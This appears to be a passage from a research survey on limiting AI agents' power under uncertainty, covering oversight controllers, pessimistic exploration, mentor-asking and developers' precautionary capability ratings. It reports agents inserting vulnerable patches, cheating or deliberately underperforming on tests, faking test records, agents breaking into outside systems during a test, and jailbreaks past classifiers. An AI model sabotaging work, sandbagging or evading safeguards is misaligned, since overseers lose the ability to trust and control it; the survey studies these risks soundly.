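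The last column below is calculated from the first and last rows and does not appear in the paper. It gives the expected solve rate of an agent that chooses randomly between the baseline and the most thorough patch, with the probabilities set so that its expected share of vulnerable patches matches CCO's.

| Method | Vulnerable patches accepted | Tasks solved | Solved by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
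| Always the baseline | 0% | 12.0% | 12.0% |
| CCO, 1% target | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| CCO, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| CCO, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
| CCO, 20% target | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| CCO, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |
| Unconstrained | 55.0% | 29.0% | 29.0% |

CCO stayed close to its targets but solved only slightly more tasks than random choice would have, about two more out of 300 at the 5 per cent target. The controller can reach a target rate even with weak overseers by using the baseline more often. Solving more tasks at the same rate requires overseers that can tell good patches from bad ones. Unlike random choice, CCO finds the right balance without knowing in advance how often the agent will misbehave.

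Overman and Bayati also compared CCO with a form of veto. Overseers voted on each patch, and the system adjusted the score needed for approval to meet the same target. The two methods had similar violation rates when conditions were stable. When the chance of sabotage jumped from 20 to 80 per cent, the veto accepted vulnerable patches in 18.2 per cent of tasks and CCO in 6.1 per cent, compared with a target of 5 per cent. This result doesn't show that penalties are generally better than vetoes, because the two methods also used different rules for adjusting to new evidence.

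Changing the baseline made little difference to the violation rate. With a 10 per cent target, four ways of choosing the baseline gave rates between 9.8 and 11.1 per cent.

The second test used two games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text adventures with moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five Haiku 4.5 overseers each looked for a different kind of wrongdoing. The loss counted only violations that the agent could have avoided by choosing another available action.

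| Method | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250 |
| CCO, 5% target | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316 |
| CCO, 10% target | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332 |
| CCO, 15% target | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343 |
| Unconstrained | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435 |

In the first game, CCO with a 15 per cent target cut violations substantially without reducing reward. In the second, the same target reduced reward by about a fifth compared with the unconstrained agent. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations, so the results depend on that model's moral judgements. The 13 kinds of violation include deception and stealing but not gaining power.

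A gridworld test compared CCO with AUP, using Q-values as the overseers' scores. The agent had to cross a grid without harming animals, whose numbers varied with the seasons. At nearly equal violation rates of about 23 per cent, CCO earned a reward of 70 and AUP with a fixed λ earned 62. The fixed λ made the agent wait too long in winter, when there were few animals to harm. This is evidence for adjusting λ when conditions change, though the experiment measured harm rather than power.

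### What the controller can't observe

CCO learns only from reported losses. If monitoring misses half of all violations, the controller can hold the reported rate at 5 per cent while the true rate is 10 per cent. Overman and Bayati prove that random errors in the reports average out and that short delays do little harm, but a consistent bias does not disappear.

This is a major obstacle to using CCO to limit power. An agent that gains administrator rights and doesn't use them may cause no visible loss, so the controller would lower λ. Designers could count each unauthorised login as a loss, but CCO would then limit the rate of detected logins, not the power they give the agent. A login with broad access would count the same as one with almost none.

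Steps without a loss also lower λ, which lets the agent depart further from the baseline. With α at 0.05 and η at 0.3, a thousand such steps lower λ by 15. In the basic rule λ can become negative, and the agent then earns a bonus for departing from the baseline. Overman and Bayati prevented this in the SWE-bench test by not letting λ fall below zero.

They acknowledge that CCO is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes. In the example with λ̄ = 3 and λ₀ = 0, the bound allows about 11 violations beyond the target rate, however low the target is. Starting at λ̄ reduces this allowance to one, but designers would need to know λ̄ in advance, and one violation may be too many. The method also needs a safe baseline, which may not exist for an agent that already controls something important, such as a power grid.

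### Calibrating before deployment

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a policy already known to be safe, to avoid learning from losses during deployment. For each action, it limits the ratio of a new policy's probability of taking that action to the safe policy's. Suppose the safe policy caused harm once in 1,000 records, through an action that the new policy is 20 times as likely to take. Reweighting the records gives an estimated harm rate of 2 per cent. Limiting the ratio to 10 reduces the estimate to about 1 per cent.

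Prinster and colleagues start with the most cautious limit and relax it only while every policy considered so far passes a test with a safety margin. They do this because choosing the boldest policy that looks safe would favour policies whose estimated risk happens to be too low. Under certain statistical conditions, their method keeps the expected loss within the user's target from the first deployment. They tested it on tasks including designing biological molecules, where a moderate limit sometimes improved results because the system wasted fewer attempts on unusable designs.

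This method offers some protection against the agent gaining power, and it doesn't require a power estimate. If the safe policy never used the unfamiliar tool, the new policy can't use it either, however high the limit on the ratio is set. But if the safe policy occasionally used the tool for harmless jobs, the records would support using it more often, even though they don't show what else the agent could have done with it.

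## What pessimism costs and how learning can reduce it

Barring an agent from every tool that its safe policy never used protects well against dangerous tools but wastes harmless ones. In the example with three world models, an agent that always runs the script instead of the unfamiliar tool gives up 1.89 per job on average. If model A is true, it gives up 3,000 over a thousand jobs, even if one look at the tool's permissions would have shown that the tool was harmless.

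### Refusing an action teaches the agent nothing about it

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a simple form of this problem. In each round, the agent sees a situation and either follows a policy it already has or abstains. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Abstaining earns 0 and gives no information about what the policy would have earned. The policy does well in familiar situations, and its rewards in any two situations differ by at most L times the distance between them.

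Some caution is provably necessary, because an agent that always follows its policy in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if extremely unfamiliar situations are common enough.

They also prove that caution sometimes can't succeed. Suppose L is 1, there are 1,000 rounds, and every situation is 1,000 units away from the familiar one. The policy might always earn 1 per round or always lose 999 per round, and the agent can't tell which until it tries the policy. Trying it once loses 999 in the harmful case, and never trying it forgoes a total of 1,000 in the harmless case, so no algorithm does well in both.

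Liaw and Plaut's algorithm works between these extremes. It follows the policy only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops wherever the evidence already shows harm. The region is larger when the agent has more rounds ahead. If the situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the average loss per round approaches zero, although the bound on the loss worsens exponentially with the number of features that describe a situation. These results are about reward, and nobody has tested the method on power. The software agent's tool looks more like the impossible case, because using it is a single step to something far from anything the agent has tried.

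Caution can even keep an agent from taking the safe option. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) describes a maze with two paths to a goal. The short path usually has a low cost, but a guard occasionally appears and makes the cost very high. The long path has a fixed cost within the allowed limit. An agent trained to avoid rare high costs should take the long path, but when the guard appeared rarely enough, the agent took neither. McCarthy and colleagues think it had overestimated the cost of the long path and explored too little to correct the error.

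Their solution is to collect data with a separate policy that uses high estimates of reward and low estimates of cost, while the policy they are training stays risk-averse. This let the agent find the long path. The experiment mainly concerns randomness within a known kind of world, rather than uncertainty about which world model is correct. Using the same solution to limit an agent's power would be risky, because the data-collecting policy would assume its power is small when the estimate is uncertain.

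### How small margins add up

Even a small margin can rule out a long plan. Suppose a plan takes 50 steps and earns 5 in total. Each step increases the agent's power by 0.02 units, but the agent adds a margin of 0.1 to each estimate. With a penalty weight of 1, the true penalty is 1 and the plan is worth 4. The pessimistic penalty is 6, so the plan appears to be worth −1.

Now suppose the agent could also do the job in one step with a well-understood tool that adds 3 units of power. That plan scores 2, so the agent chooses it, even though it gives the agent three times as much power as the safer plan. The safer plan scores worse because it has more uncertain steps, and pessimism penalizes each one.

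If the errors in the 50 estimates are independent, they partly cancel, and a combined margin of about 0.7 instead of 5 might be enough. The agent would then choose the longer plan. But errors that all come from one mistaken assumption don't cancel, so designers need a reason to believe the errors are independent before they use the smaller margin.

With very little data, the margins can cover the whole scale. Suppose power can't exceed 10 and the agent reduces any higher estimate to 10. If every margin is at least 9, the estimates for doing nothing, running the script and using the tool are all 10. The effect depends on how the agent uses them:

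- A penalty on total power subtracts the same amount from every option, so the agent uses the tool, as it would with no penalty.
- If doing nothing is free and the other two actions pay for a rise of 9, the script scores −4 and the tool −1, so the agent does nothing.
- A cap of 5 rules out all three options.

The estimates become useful again only when evidence lowers some of them below the maximum. Until then, more pessimism can't help the agent tell a dangerous action from a harmless one.

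### Finding a useful level of caution

Gaskett found that planning for the worst possible outcome did more harm than good. That finding is about reward, but the same could happen with power. If one route has a one-in-a-million chance of disaster and another has a 50% chance of the same disaster, an agent that considers only the worst outcome rates them equally and may choose the second because it is slightly shorter.

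The β rule in Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids this extreme by leaving out improbable world models. In a post introducing the agent, Cohen wrote that he didn't know how useful it would be if it were pessimistic enough for people to be confident it was safe. He added that it might never become particularly superhuman, and that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act. In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah described the risk as an agent that always defers to its mentor. The mentor theorem doesn't remove this worry, because an agent that has stopped asking for help may just copy its mentor.

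Cohen also suspects, but has not proved, that preventing the agent from seizing control of its reward takes much less pessimism than guaranteeing that it never causes a particular disaster. If so, some settings may be both useful and reasonably safe.

Intermediate values of β are hard to choose because the agent's behaviour can change abruptly as β increases. In the three-model example, the agent switches from the tool to the script when β reaches 0.9. If the probabilities of A, B and C were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 instead, it would switch at 0.5. With a β of 0.7, the agent would therefore avoid the tool in the second case but not in the first.

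More caution isn't always safer. Suppose a faulty program is deleting a company's files and the agent finds an unfamiliar command. The agent should use the command if it would stop the deletion, but not if it would speed the deletion up. No general level of caution about new actions is right in both cases, so the agent needs evidence about what the command does.

### Expanding outward from safe policies

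*Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* divides safe exploration into three tasks: finding a set of policies that are safe even under a pessimistic estimate, improving the agent's policy within that set, and expanding the set. Its algorithm, CERL, mainly addresses the first two. An agent that doesn't expand the set can stay safe forever without reaching the best safe policy.

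In *ACTSAFE*, As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) present an algorithm that also expands the set. It limits cost, not power, and works as follows:

1. The agent starts with at least one policy that it knows is within the cost limit, perhaps from a simulator or recorded demonstrations.
2. From its data, it builds a world model that gives a predicted next state and a range of uncertainty for every action. Any model within the range counts as plausible.
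3. It calculates the highest cost that each safe policy could have in any plausible model. It then adds new policies that are similar enough to a safe one that the difference can't take them over the limit.
4. It runs the safe policy that would visit the situations it is most uncertain about, and updates the model.
5. After a set number of episodes, it switches to pursuing reward within the safe set.

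For example, suppose the limit is 25, a safe policy has a pessimistic cost of 20, and a new policy could add up to 8 to that cost. The total of 28 exceeds the limit. If more data about the safe policy lowers its pessimistic cost to 16, the total becomes 24 and the agent can try the new policy.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the limit. The agent also eventually finds a policy nearly as good as the best one it could reach in a given number of expansions. The proof assumes that the world and its costs change smoothly and that the model's uncertainty ranges are correct. If unsafe policies completely surround the safe ones, the agent never reaches a better policy on the other side. The proof also requires a lot of data for long tasks, because doubling the length of an episode multiplies the required number of episodes by at least 64.

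One experiment tested pessimism on two standard control problems, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a moving cart. The pendulum's angular speed was never allowed to exceed 6. The agent explored for ten episodes and then planned for a reward it already knew. With pessimism, it stayed within the limit while exploring. A version that used only the model's average prediction broke the limit, and so did OPAX, an algorithm that explores without regard to safety. However, the pessimistic agent ended with a lower reward than either.

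Results were similar on Safety-Gym's robot tasks. ActSafe had much lower safety costs during learning than LAMBDA and slightly lower rewards. CERL also did slightly worse than LAMBDA at the end of training on one of its three tasks. ActSafe did not enforce the cost limit during a warm-up period of 200,000 steps, 4 per cent of its training. A designer could not safely leave a limit on power unenforced for such a period if one action could give the agent lasting access.

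Pessimism doesn't always slow learning. On a harder version of the cart task, ActSafe learned enough in a million exploratory steps, while OPAX failed after a million and succeeded after 1.25 million. As and colleagues explain that ActSafe had a smaller space to explore, so it reached the rewarding states sooner. Deliberate exploration within the safe set also helped. On three tasks with rare rewards, ActSafe did much better than a version that only pursued reward, and it exceeded the cost limit only once.

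Expanding the set outward works for cost because similar policies usually have similar costs, but a small change in policy can cause a large change in power. If one policy types an administrator's password correctly and another gets the last character wrong, they differ by a single keystroke, but only the first gains administrator rights. Any correct bound on the difference in their power must be at least as large as the power those rights give, so the set may never expand past that point.

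### Simulation and offline data

An agent can gather some of its evidence where mistakes do no lasting damage. In one experiment, As and colleagues let ActSafe explore a simulated robot for 300,000 steps, then changed the robot's motor response and the floor friction to imitate a move from a simulator to the real world. The agent didn't always handle the change safely without pessimism and an optimiser designed to stay within limits, but it sometimes earned less reward with them. Simulated data reduced the need for dangerous exploration, but the agent still needed a margin for differences between the simulator and the world.

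SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, gets its cautious fallback policy from a simulator or a small set of recorded data. It then trains a new policy in its learned world model, where each simulated run ends as soon as the fallback takes over. The new policy therefore trains only on the parts of a task that the agent could carry out without the fallback.

To estimate how much power an unfamiliar tool gives an agent, designers could let the agent use it in a copy of a company's computer system with fake files and passwords. This would show whether the tool gives access to other accounts in the copy. If the designers forgot an old administrator account in the real system, the copy would lack it and the estimate would be too low.

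Records from human administrators could also help, because they show what administrator rights allow without giving those rights to the agent. Designers should use these records to train the system that estimates power, and keep them away from the agent. Otherwise the agent would learn how to use administrator rights, which would make it more powerful if it ever obtained them. Both uses are plausible but untested.

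### Asking a mentor

Sometimes there is no safe way to experiment. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. One action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing the agent can observe shows which is which. A mentor who already knows can solve the problem by telling the agent which action to take.

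In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) asked whether an agent could rely on a mentor less and less without becoming dangerous. In their model, each action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable mistake, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities. The agent never observes the probabilities, and its only feedback is the action the mentor would take when it asks.

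The agent can learn from a mentor's answer only if the answer also applies to similar situations. Their main assumption, which they call local generalisation, is

$$|\mu(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu(x, \pi^m(x'))| \le L\,\|x-x'\|$$

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and π^m(x) is the mentor's action in situation x. If the agent in situation x takes the action the mentor chose in x′, the added risk is at most L times the distance between the two situations.

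This isn't enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that gradually stops asking its mentor for help is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections and picks the right action in each at random, so the agent can't learn about one section from an answer about another. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, L is 1, and the agent acts a million times but asks about very few sections. It guesses wrong about half a million times. Each wrong guess adds an average risk of only 1 in 40,000, but together they leave the agent with about a 4 in a million chance of avoiding catastrophe.

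The problem becomes solvable if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. For some classes, the situations must also be spread out enough that an adversary can't choose each one exactly. The agent then does the following:

1. It uses the mentor's past answers to predict what the mentor would do now.
2. It finds the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action.
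3. If even that situation is too different, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted action. It also asks occasionally at random, so that its predictions keep improving.

Learning keeps wrong predictions rare, and the similarity check limits the harm from each one. For example, with L at 1 and a distance threshold of 0.001, 50 wrong predictions add at most 0.05 to the total risk. As runs get longer, the total added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero. Added risk is measured relative to the mentor, so an agent that learns from a careless mentor will also be careless.

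The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also earn reward in an environment that is never reset and where actions can have permanent effects. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the limit, the agent's average reward is at least as high as the mentor's, while the agent asks for help less and less often. They don't assume that the agent knows a safe policy in advance.

The improvement can be extremely slow. If n numbers describe each situation and the run lasts T steps, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question falls roughly as T^(−1/(2n+2)). Ignoring constants, an agent with one number per situation asks on about 3 per cent of a million steps. With ten numbers, it asks on about 53 per cent, and it would need 10²² steps to get down to 10 per cent. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, partly because it needs a perfect measure of how similar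 two situations are. They suggest that starting with recorded data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

The agent never observes the probabilities μ, so the same behaviour satisfies the bound for every μ that meets the assumption. Designers can therefore define μ as the probability that an action does not push the agent's power above a limit, without calculating it. The proved guarantee then covers power, provided local generalisation holds for that definition.

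That condition is demanding. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer rose sharply at 3 mm, a good measure of similarity would have to treat the two spots as very different. In the same way, two servers may have almost identical descriptions, but the second may store an administrator's password. An agent that considers them similar could take an action on the second server that was harmless when the mentor took it on the first, and gain far more access.

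A mentor's answer also shows the agent only what a trusted person would do, not how much power an action gives. This can make an estimate of that power unnecessary, but it doesn't make the estimate more accurate.

### Why power is harder to learn about than cost

A robot can learn how harmful some actions are while doing little damage, for example by touching an obstacle at low speed and backing away. But an agent that tests administrator rights by using them already has the power that the penalty was supposed to discourage.

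Taking the rights away may not undo the test. The agent could have created another account or copied a password. Even if it did neither, it now knows how to use the rights. Suppose administrator rights give an agent 3 units of power if it doesn't know the administrator commands and 10 if it does. The test makes the estimate more certain, but it also raises the agent's power under any later administrator account from 3 to 10. If designers count everything the agent could learn, the estimate is 10 from the start, and they need other evidence to support it.

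A separate program could test the tool and report the result, so that the agent learns neither the commands nor the passwords. The program would have to be at least as capable as the agent, or it might miss something that the agent could do. Designers could also read the tool's list of permissions, although the list doesn't show what an agent could achieve by combining the permissions.

If the agent must do the testing, designers could grant it access in stages, starting with permission to read one folder, followed by permission to change it. This resembles ActSafe's outward expansion, but it works only if designers can divide the access into small steps and withdraw each one. None of these methods has been tested experimentally as a way to lower a pessimistic power estimate.

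### Whether the agent gains by looking for reassuring evidence

An agent that could lower its penalty by learning more might have a strong reason to investigate. Suppose the software agent can inspect the tool and find out which of the three world models is true. If it learns that A or B is true, it uses the tool and scores 8 under A or 7 under B. If it learns that C is true, it runs the script and scores 4.7. The average is 7.37. Whether the agent sees this as an improvement depends on how it values plans.

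| How the agent values a plan | Score without inspecting | Score after a free inspection | Most it would pay to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the models | 6.8 | 7.37 | 0.57 |
| Highest penalty now, but an average over what it might find | 4.7 | 7.37 | 2.67 |
| Worst case for the whole plan | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0 |

The second agent values an inspection almost five times as much as the first does, because the inspection would probably remove a penalty that now keeps it from using the tool. The third agent sees no benefit because, in its worst case, C is true and the inspection only confirms it. An agent that is pessimistic about what it will discover, as well as about its present estimate, may therefore never investigate, even when the inspection is safe and requires almost no resources.

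Designers who want the agent to learn might prefer the second rule, but it also gives the agent a reason to look for weak evidence. Suppose a test always passes if A or B is true and passes half of the time if C is true. If C's probability is 0.10, the test passes 95 per cent of the time, and a pass lowers that probability to about 0.053. Under the β rule with β at 0.9, C is then excluded and the tool's penalty falls from 9 to 1.

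On average, the test reduces the penalty from 9 to 1.4. The average estimate of the tool's power over both possible results stays at 2.2. An agent that uses averages and updates its probabilities correctly can never expect a test to lower its estimate of an action's power, but an agent that ignores models below some cut-off can. If C is true, this test would mislead the second agent half of the time.

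A much lower cut-off protects against this. With the α rule set just low enough for a 95 per cent guarantee, C would stay in the set until the tool had passed the test five times in a row. If C is true, the chance of five passes in a row is 1 in 32, or about 3 per cent. The guarantee holds even when the agent chooses the tests.

Pessimistic estimation doesn't protect against false records unless its world models account for them. An agent that can rerun a test and save only the passes, or edit a tool's list of permissions, can lower its penalty without learning anything about its power. Designers can let the agent request a test, but someone else should run it and record every result.

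## How AI developers act when a model's capabilities are uncertain

Careful record-keeping stops an agent from faking its test results, but even accurate results may not show everything a system can do. AI developers face this problem when they release a language model. If they can't rule out a dangerous capability, they sometimes treat the model as though it has it, which is the closest current practice to a pessimistic power estimate.

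This practice is still quite different from a power penalty. A capability rating describes what a model can do in general, whatever it has access to, while power also depends on the agent's present situation. People also make the judgement themselves, and they respond by adding safeguards, such as filters on requests and limits on who can use the model, rather than by subtracting from the model's reward. These cases therefore provide evidence about capability, and applying it to power is at best plausible.

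### Why tests give a lower bound

Completing a task shows that a model can do it, but failing shows only that the model didn't succeed with the instructions, tools and computing time it had. Even after a long run of failures, a model can still have a small success rate, which an attacker could exploit by trying many times. Better instructions or tools could also raise that rate.

Under-elicitation is the failure to draw out everything a model can do. When Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it reported that letting the model keep notes in files improved its play at the card game Slay the Spire three times as much as it did for an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. A test without notes would have understated both models' ability, but Fable 5's by more. An allowance for untested ability that was large enough for an older model may therefore be too small for a newer one.

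A model might also underperform deliberately. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, looked for this in OpenAI's GPT-5. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an automated review of the model's written reasoning helped show that this was unlikely. METR also relied on OpenAI's answers to a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities, and might notice more often that they are being tested, than the company believes.

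Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. METR's review found many cases of GPT-5 cheating, and a model may have seen a test's answers in training. A high score is a sound lower bound on a model's capability only if testers can rule out both problems. Even then, like an EELMA score, it measures what the model did, which may be less than the most it could do.

### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

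Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires the company to apply stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, or when the company hasn't yet determined that the model is "sufficiently far below" it. This provides a margin for untested ability, although when Anthropic first used the rule, it gave no figure for how far below is sufficient.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) before it had concluded whether the model needed them. The threshold for requiring ASL-3 concerned help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic had concluded that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't need ASL-3, but warned then that models in the near future might. It did rule out that Opus 4 needed the next level up, and said it might remove the ASL-3 protections if later tests showed that the model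 was below the threshold.

The safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. They targeted extended help with making a weapon, not single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic also introduced more than 100 security controls to stop thieves from copying the model's weights, the numbers that make up the model. One control limits how fast data can leave the company's systems. At 10 megabytes per second, for example, copying a terabyte takes about 28 hours, which gives security staff time to notice.

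In July 2025, OpenAI took a similar step with ChatGPT agent, which could use a computer terminal and connect to services such as Google Drive. The company rated it "High" for biological and chemical capability, though it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, the threshold for that rating. The agent scored about the same as earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests of dangerous capabilities. OpenAI activated the safeguards for a High rating anyway, so its margin of safety came from acting on weaker evidence. It added other protections because the agent had terminal access and would reach more users.

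OpenAI then gave gpt-5-thinking the same precautionary rating. GPT-5.5 Instant was later the first Instant model the company treated as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

### OpenAI's warning about Astra

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model still in development. A model reaches that level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI based its judgment on a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. It had rated its earlier models High at most.

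OpenAI moved its work on Astra into isolated environments with restricted access to networks and tools. It paused any internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements, and it set up monitors to read the model's reasoning and interrupt risky actions, including during training. These measures come closer to limiting Astra's power than a rating does, because they reduced the number of servers it could reach, even though they did not change its ability to break into one.

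Later tests confirmed the warning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers, so it built another test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In tests led by experts, Astra escaped from a hardened browser to run commands on the computer, and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. On 1 September, 25 days after the warning, OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

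Tests like these can be dangerous. In an earlier incident that did not involve Astra, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen its defences. To get better evidence about a hacking capability, a developer may have to let the model use it, just as it may have to grant administrator rights to test them.

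OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September. At first, only a small group of testers could use it for advanced cybersecurity work. OpenAI expected legitimate users to face more friction than it ultimately wanted. It warned that its monitors might pause or stop long tasks unrelated to hacking, but didn't say how often.

### What Claude Fable 5's safety margin cost

In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was for selected organisations. Anthropic already knew that the model was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the main uncertainty for cybersecurity was whether a particular request was harmful.

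Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the company set its classifiers to block requests that were probably harmless but had a small chance of being harmful. The company calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The margin also helps against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safeguards, because a user who gets slightly past the classifiers is likely to get only harmless requests through.

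In biology, Anthropic was less sure what the model could do. It had previously blocked a narrow range of questions about biological weapons, but was no longer certain that this was enough. In one test, models had to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a virus used to deliver gene therapies. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Models of the same class as Fable 5 beat specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't specifically trained them for the task. Anthropic decided to send most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker Opus 4.8.

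Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. That figure includes requests that were rightly blocked, so it is not a false-alarm rate. It is also an average, which can hide a much higher rate for a small group of users. If biologists accounted for 2 per cent of sessions and the safeguards triggered in all of theirs, this would add only 2 percentage points to the overall figure.

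Amazon researchers found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. The US government then imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users from 12 June until 1 July. Anthropic's new classifier blocked the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, so blocking this behaviour in Fable 5 probably did little to stop attackers.

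Some blocks are hard for users to anticipate. According to an Anthropic help page, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user didn't type can trigger a block.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that its biology classifier follows. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that this reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85 per cent, while work such as virology and toxicology remained restricted. Anthropic hadn't lowered its estimate of the model's ability, and still said that Fable 5 could beat experts at some biology tasks and give significant help to someone making a biological weapon. But Anthropic had become better at separating ordinary questions from dangerous ones, so it could be just as cautious while sending fewer ordinary questions to the weaker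 model.

### When models outgrow the tests

METR measures capability with a "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that time horizons doubled every four months in METR's original results, and that METR has now added tasks that would take people far longer. METR published the update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in November 2026 as *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

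One reason for this uncertainty is that models now pass most of the older tasks, so it is hard to tell from their scores how much more they could do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon METR estimated at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the tests contained few very long tasks, and that METR had often guessed how long people would take on those instead of timing them.

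Suppose a company required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Opus 4.6 would need them if the company used the top of the interval but not if it used the best estimate. If time horizons double every four months, the interval, from 5.3 to 66 hours, spans more than 14 months of progress.

The times people took to complete the tasks are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. METR's data are therefore better for estimating how fast models are improving than for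 judging whether a particular model has crossed a fixed threshold, which companies need to know to apply their safety policies.

METR also added tasks that require judgement, where success is harder to score. Newsroom America reports that in one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These are real weaknesses in the models tested, but the results are still lower bounds on the models' capabilities.

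Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, and by November it was unclear whether the company had crossed it. The threshold applies when progress is, or is likely to be, twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. This builds in some caution because it doesn't require proof that AI caused the acceleration. Anthropic said in a financial filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already met it, based partly on an investigation by METR.

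Outsiders can't fully check that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

### Disagreement about the precaution

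*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, recommends that other developers follow OpenAI's example with ChatGPT agent. Waiting for definitive evidence could mean waiting until someone had misused the model. Anthropic also argued that applying its ASL-3 protections early let it test and refine them before it needed them. Astra is the best example in favour of acting early, because OpenAI restricted the model more than three weeks before it confirmed the danger.

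A provisional rating can also make a company's commitments harder to enforce. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* was unsure how a model that reaches ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. The commenter asked whether this distinction meant that Anthropic hadn't technically broken an earlier commitment. A company could avoid this problem by stating that a provisional rating triggers every obligation that a confirmed one would.

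Many of the blocked requests come from people doing useful work. Security staff look for the same software flaws as attackers, and vaccine researchers may have to grow the virus they want to stop. Special access helps the vetted organisations that get it, but a small team without it has to use a weaker model.

Precautionary ratings are also hard to reverse. To remove one, a developer has to show that the model is well below the threshold. Further tests that the model fails may not be convincing, because it might do better with other tools or might have deliberately underperformed. As models improve, developers may give almost every new one the high rating, and the rating would then no longer help them decide which models need the most protection.
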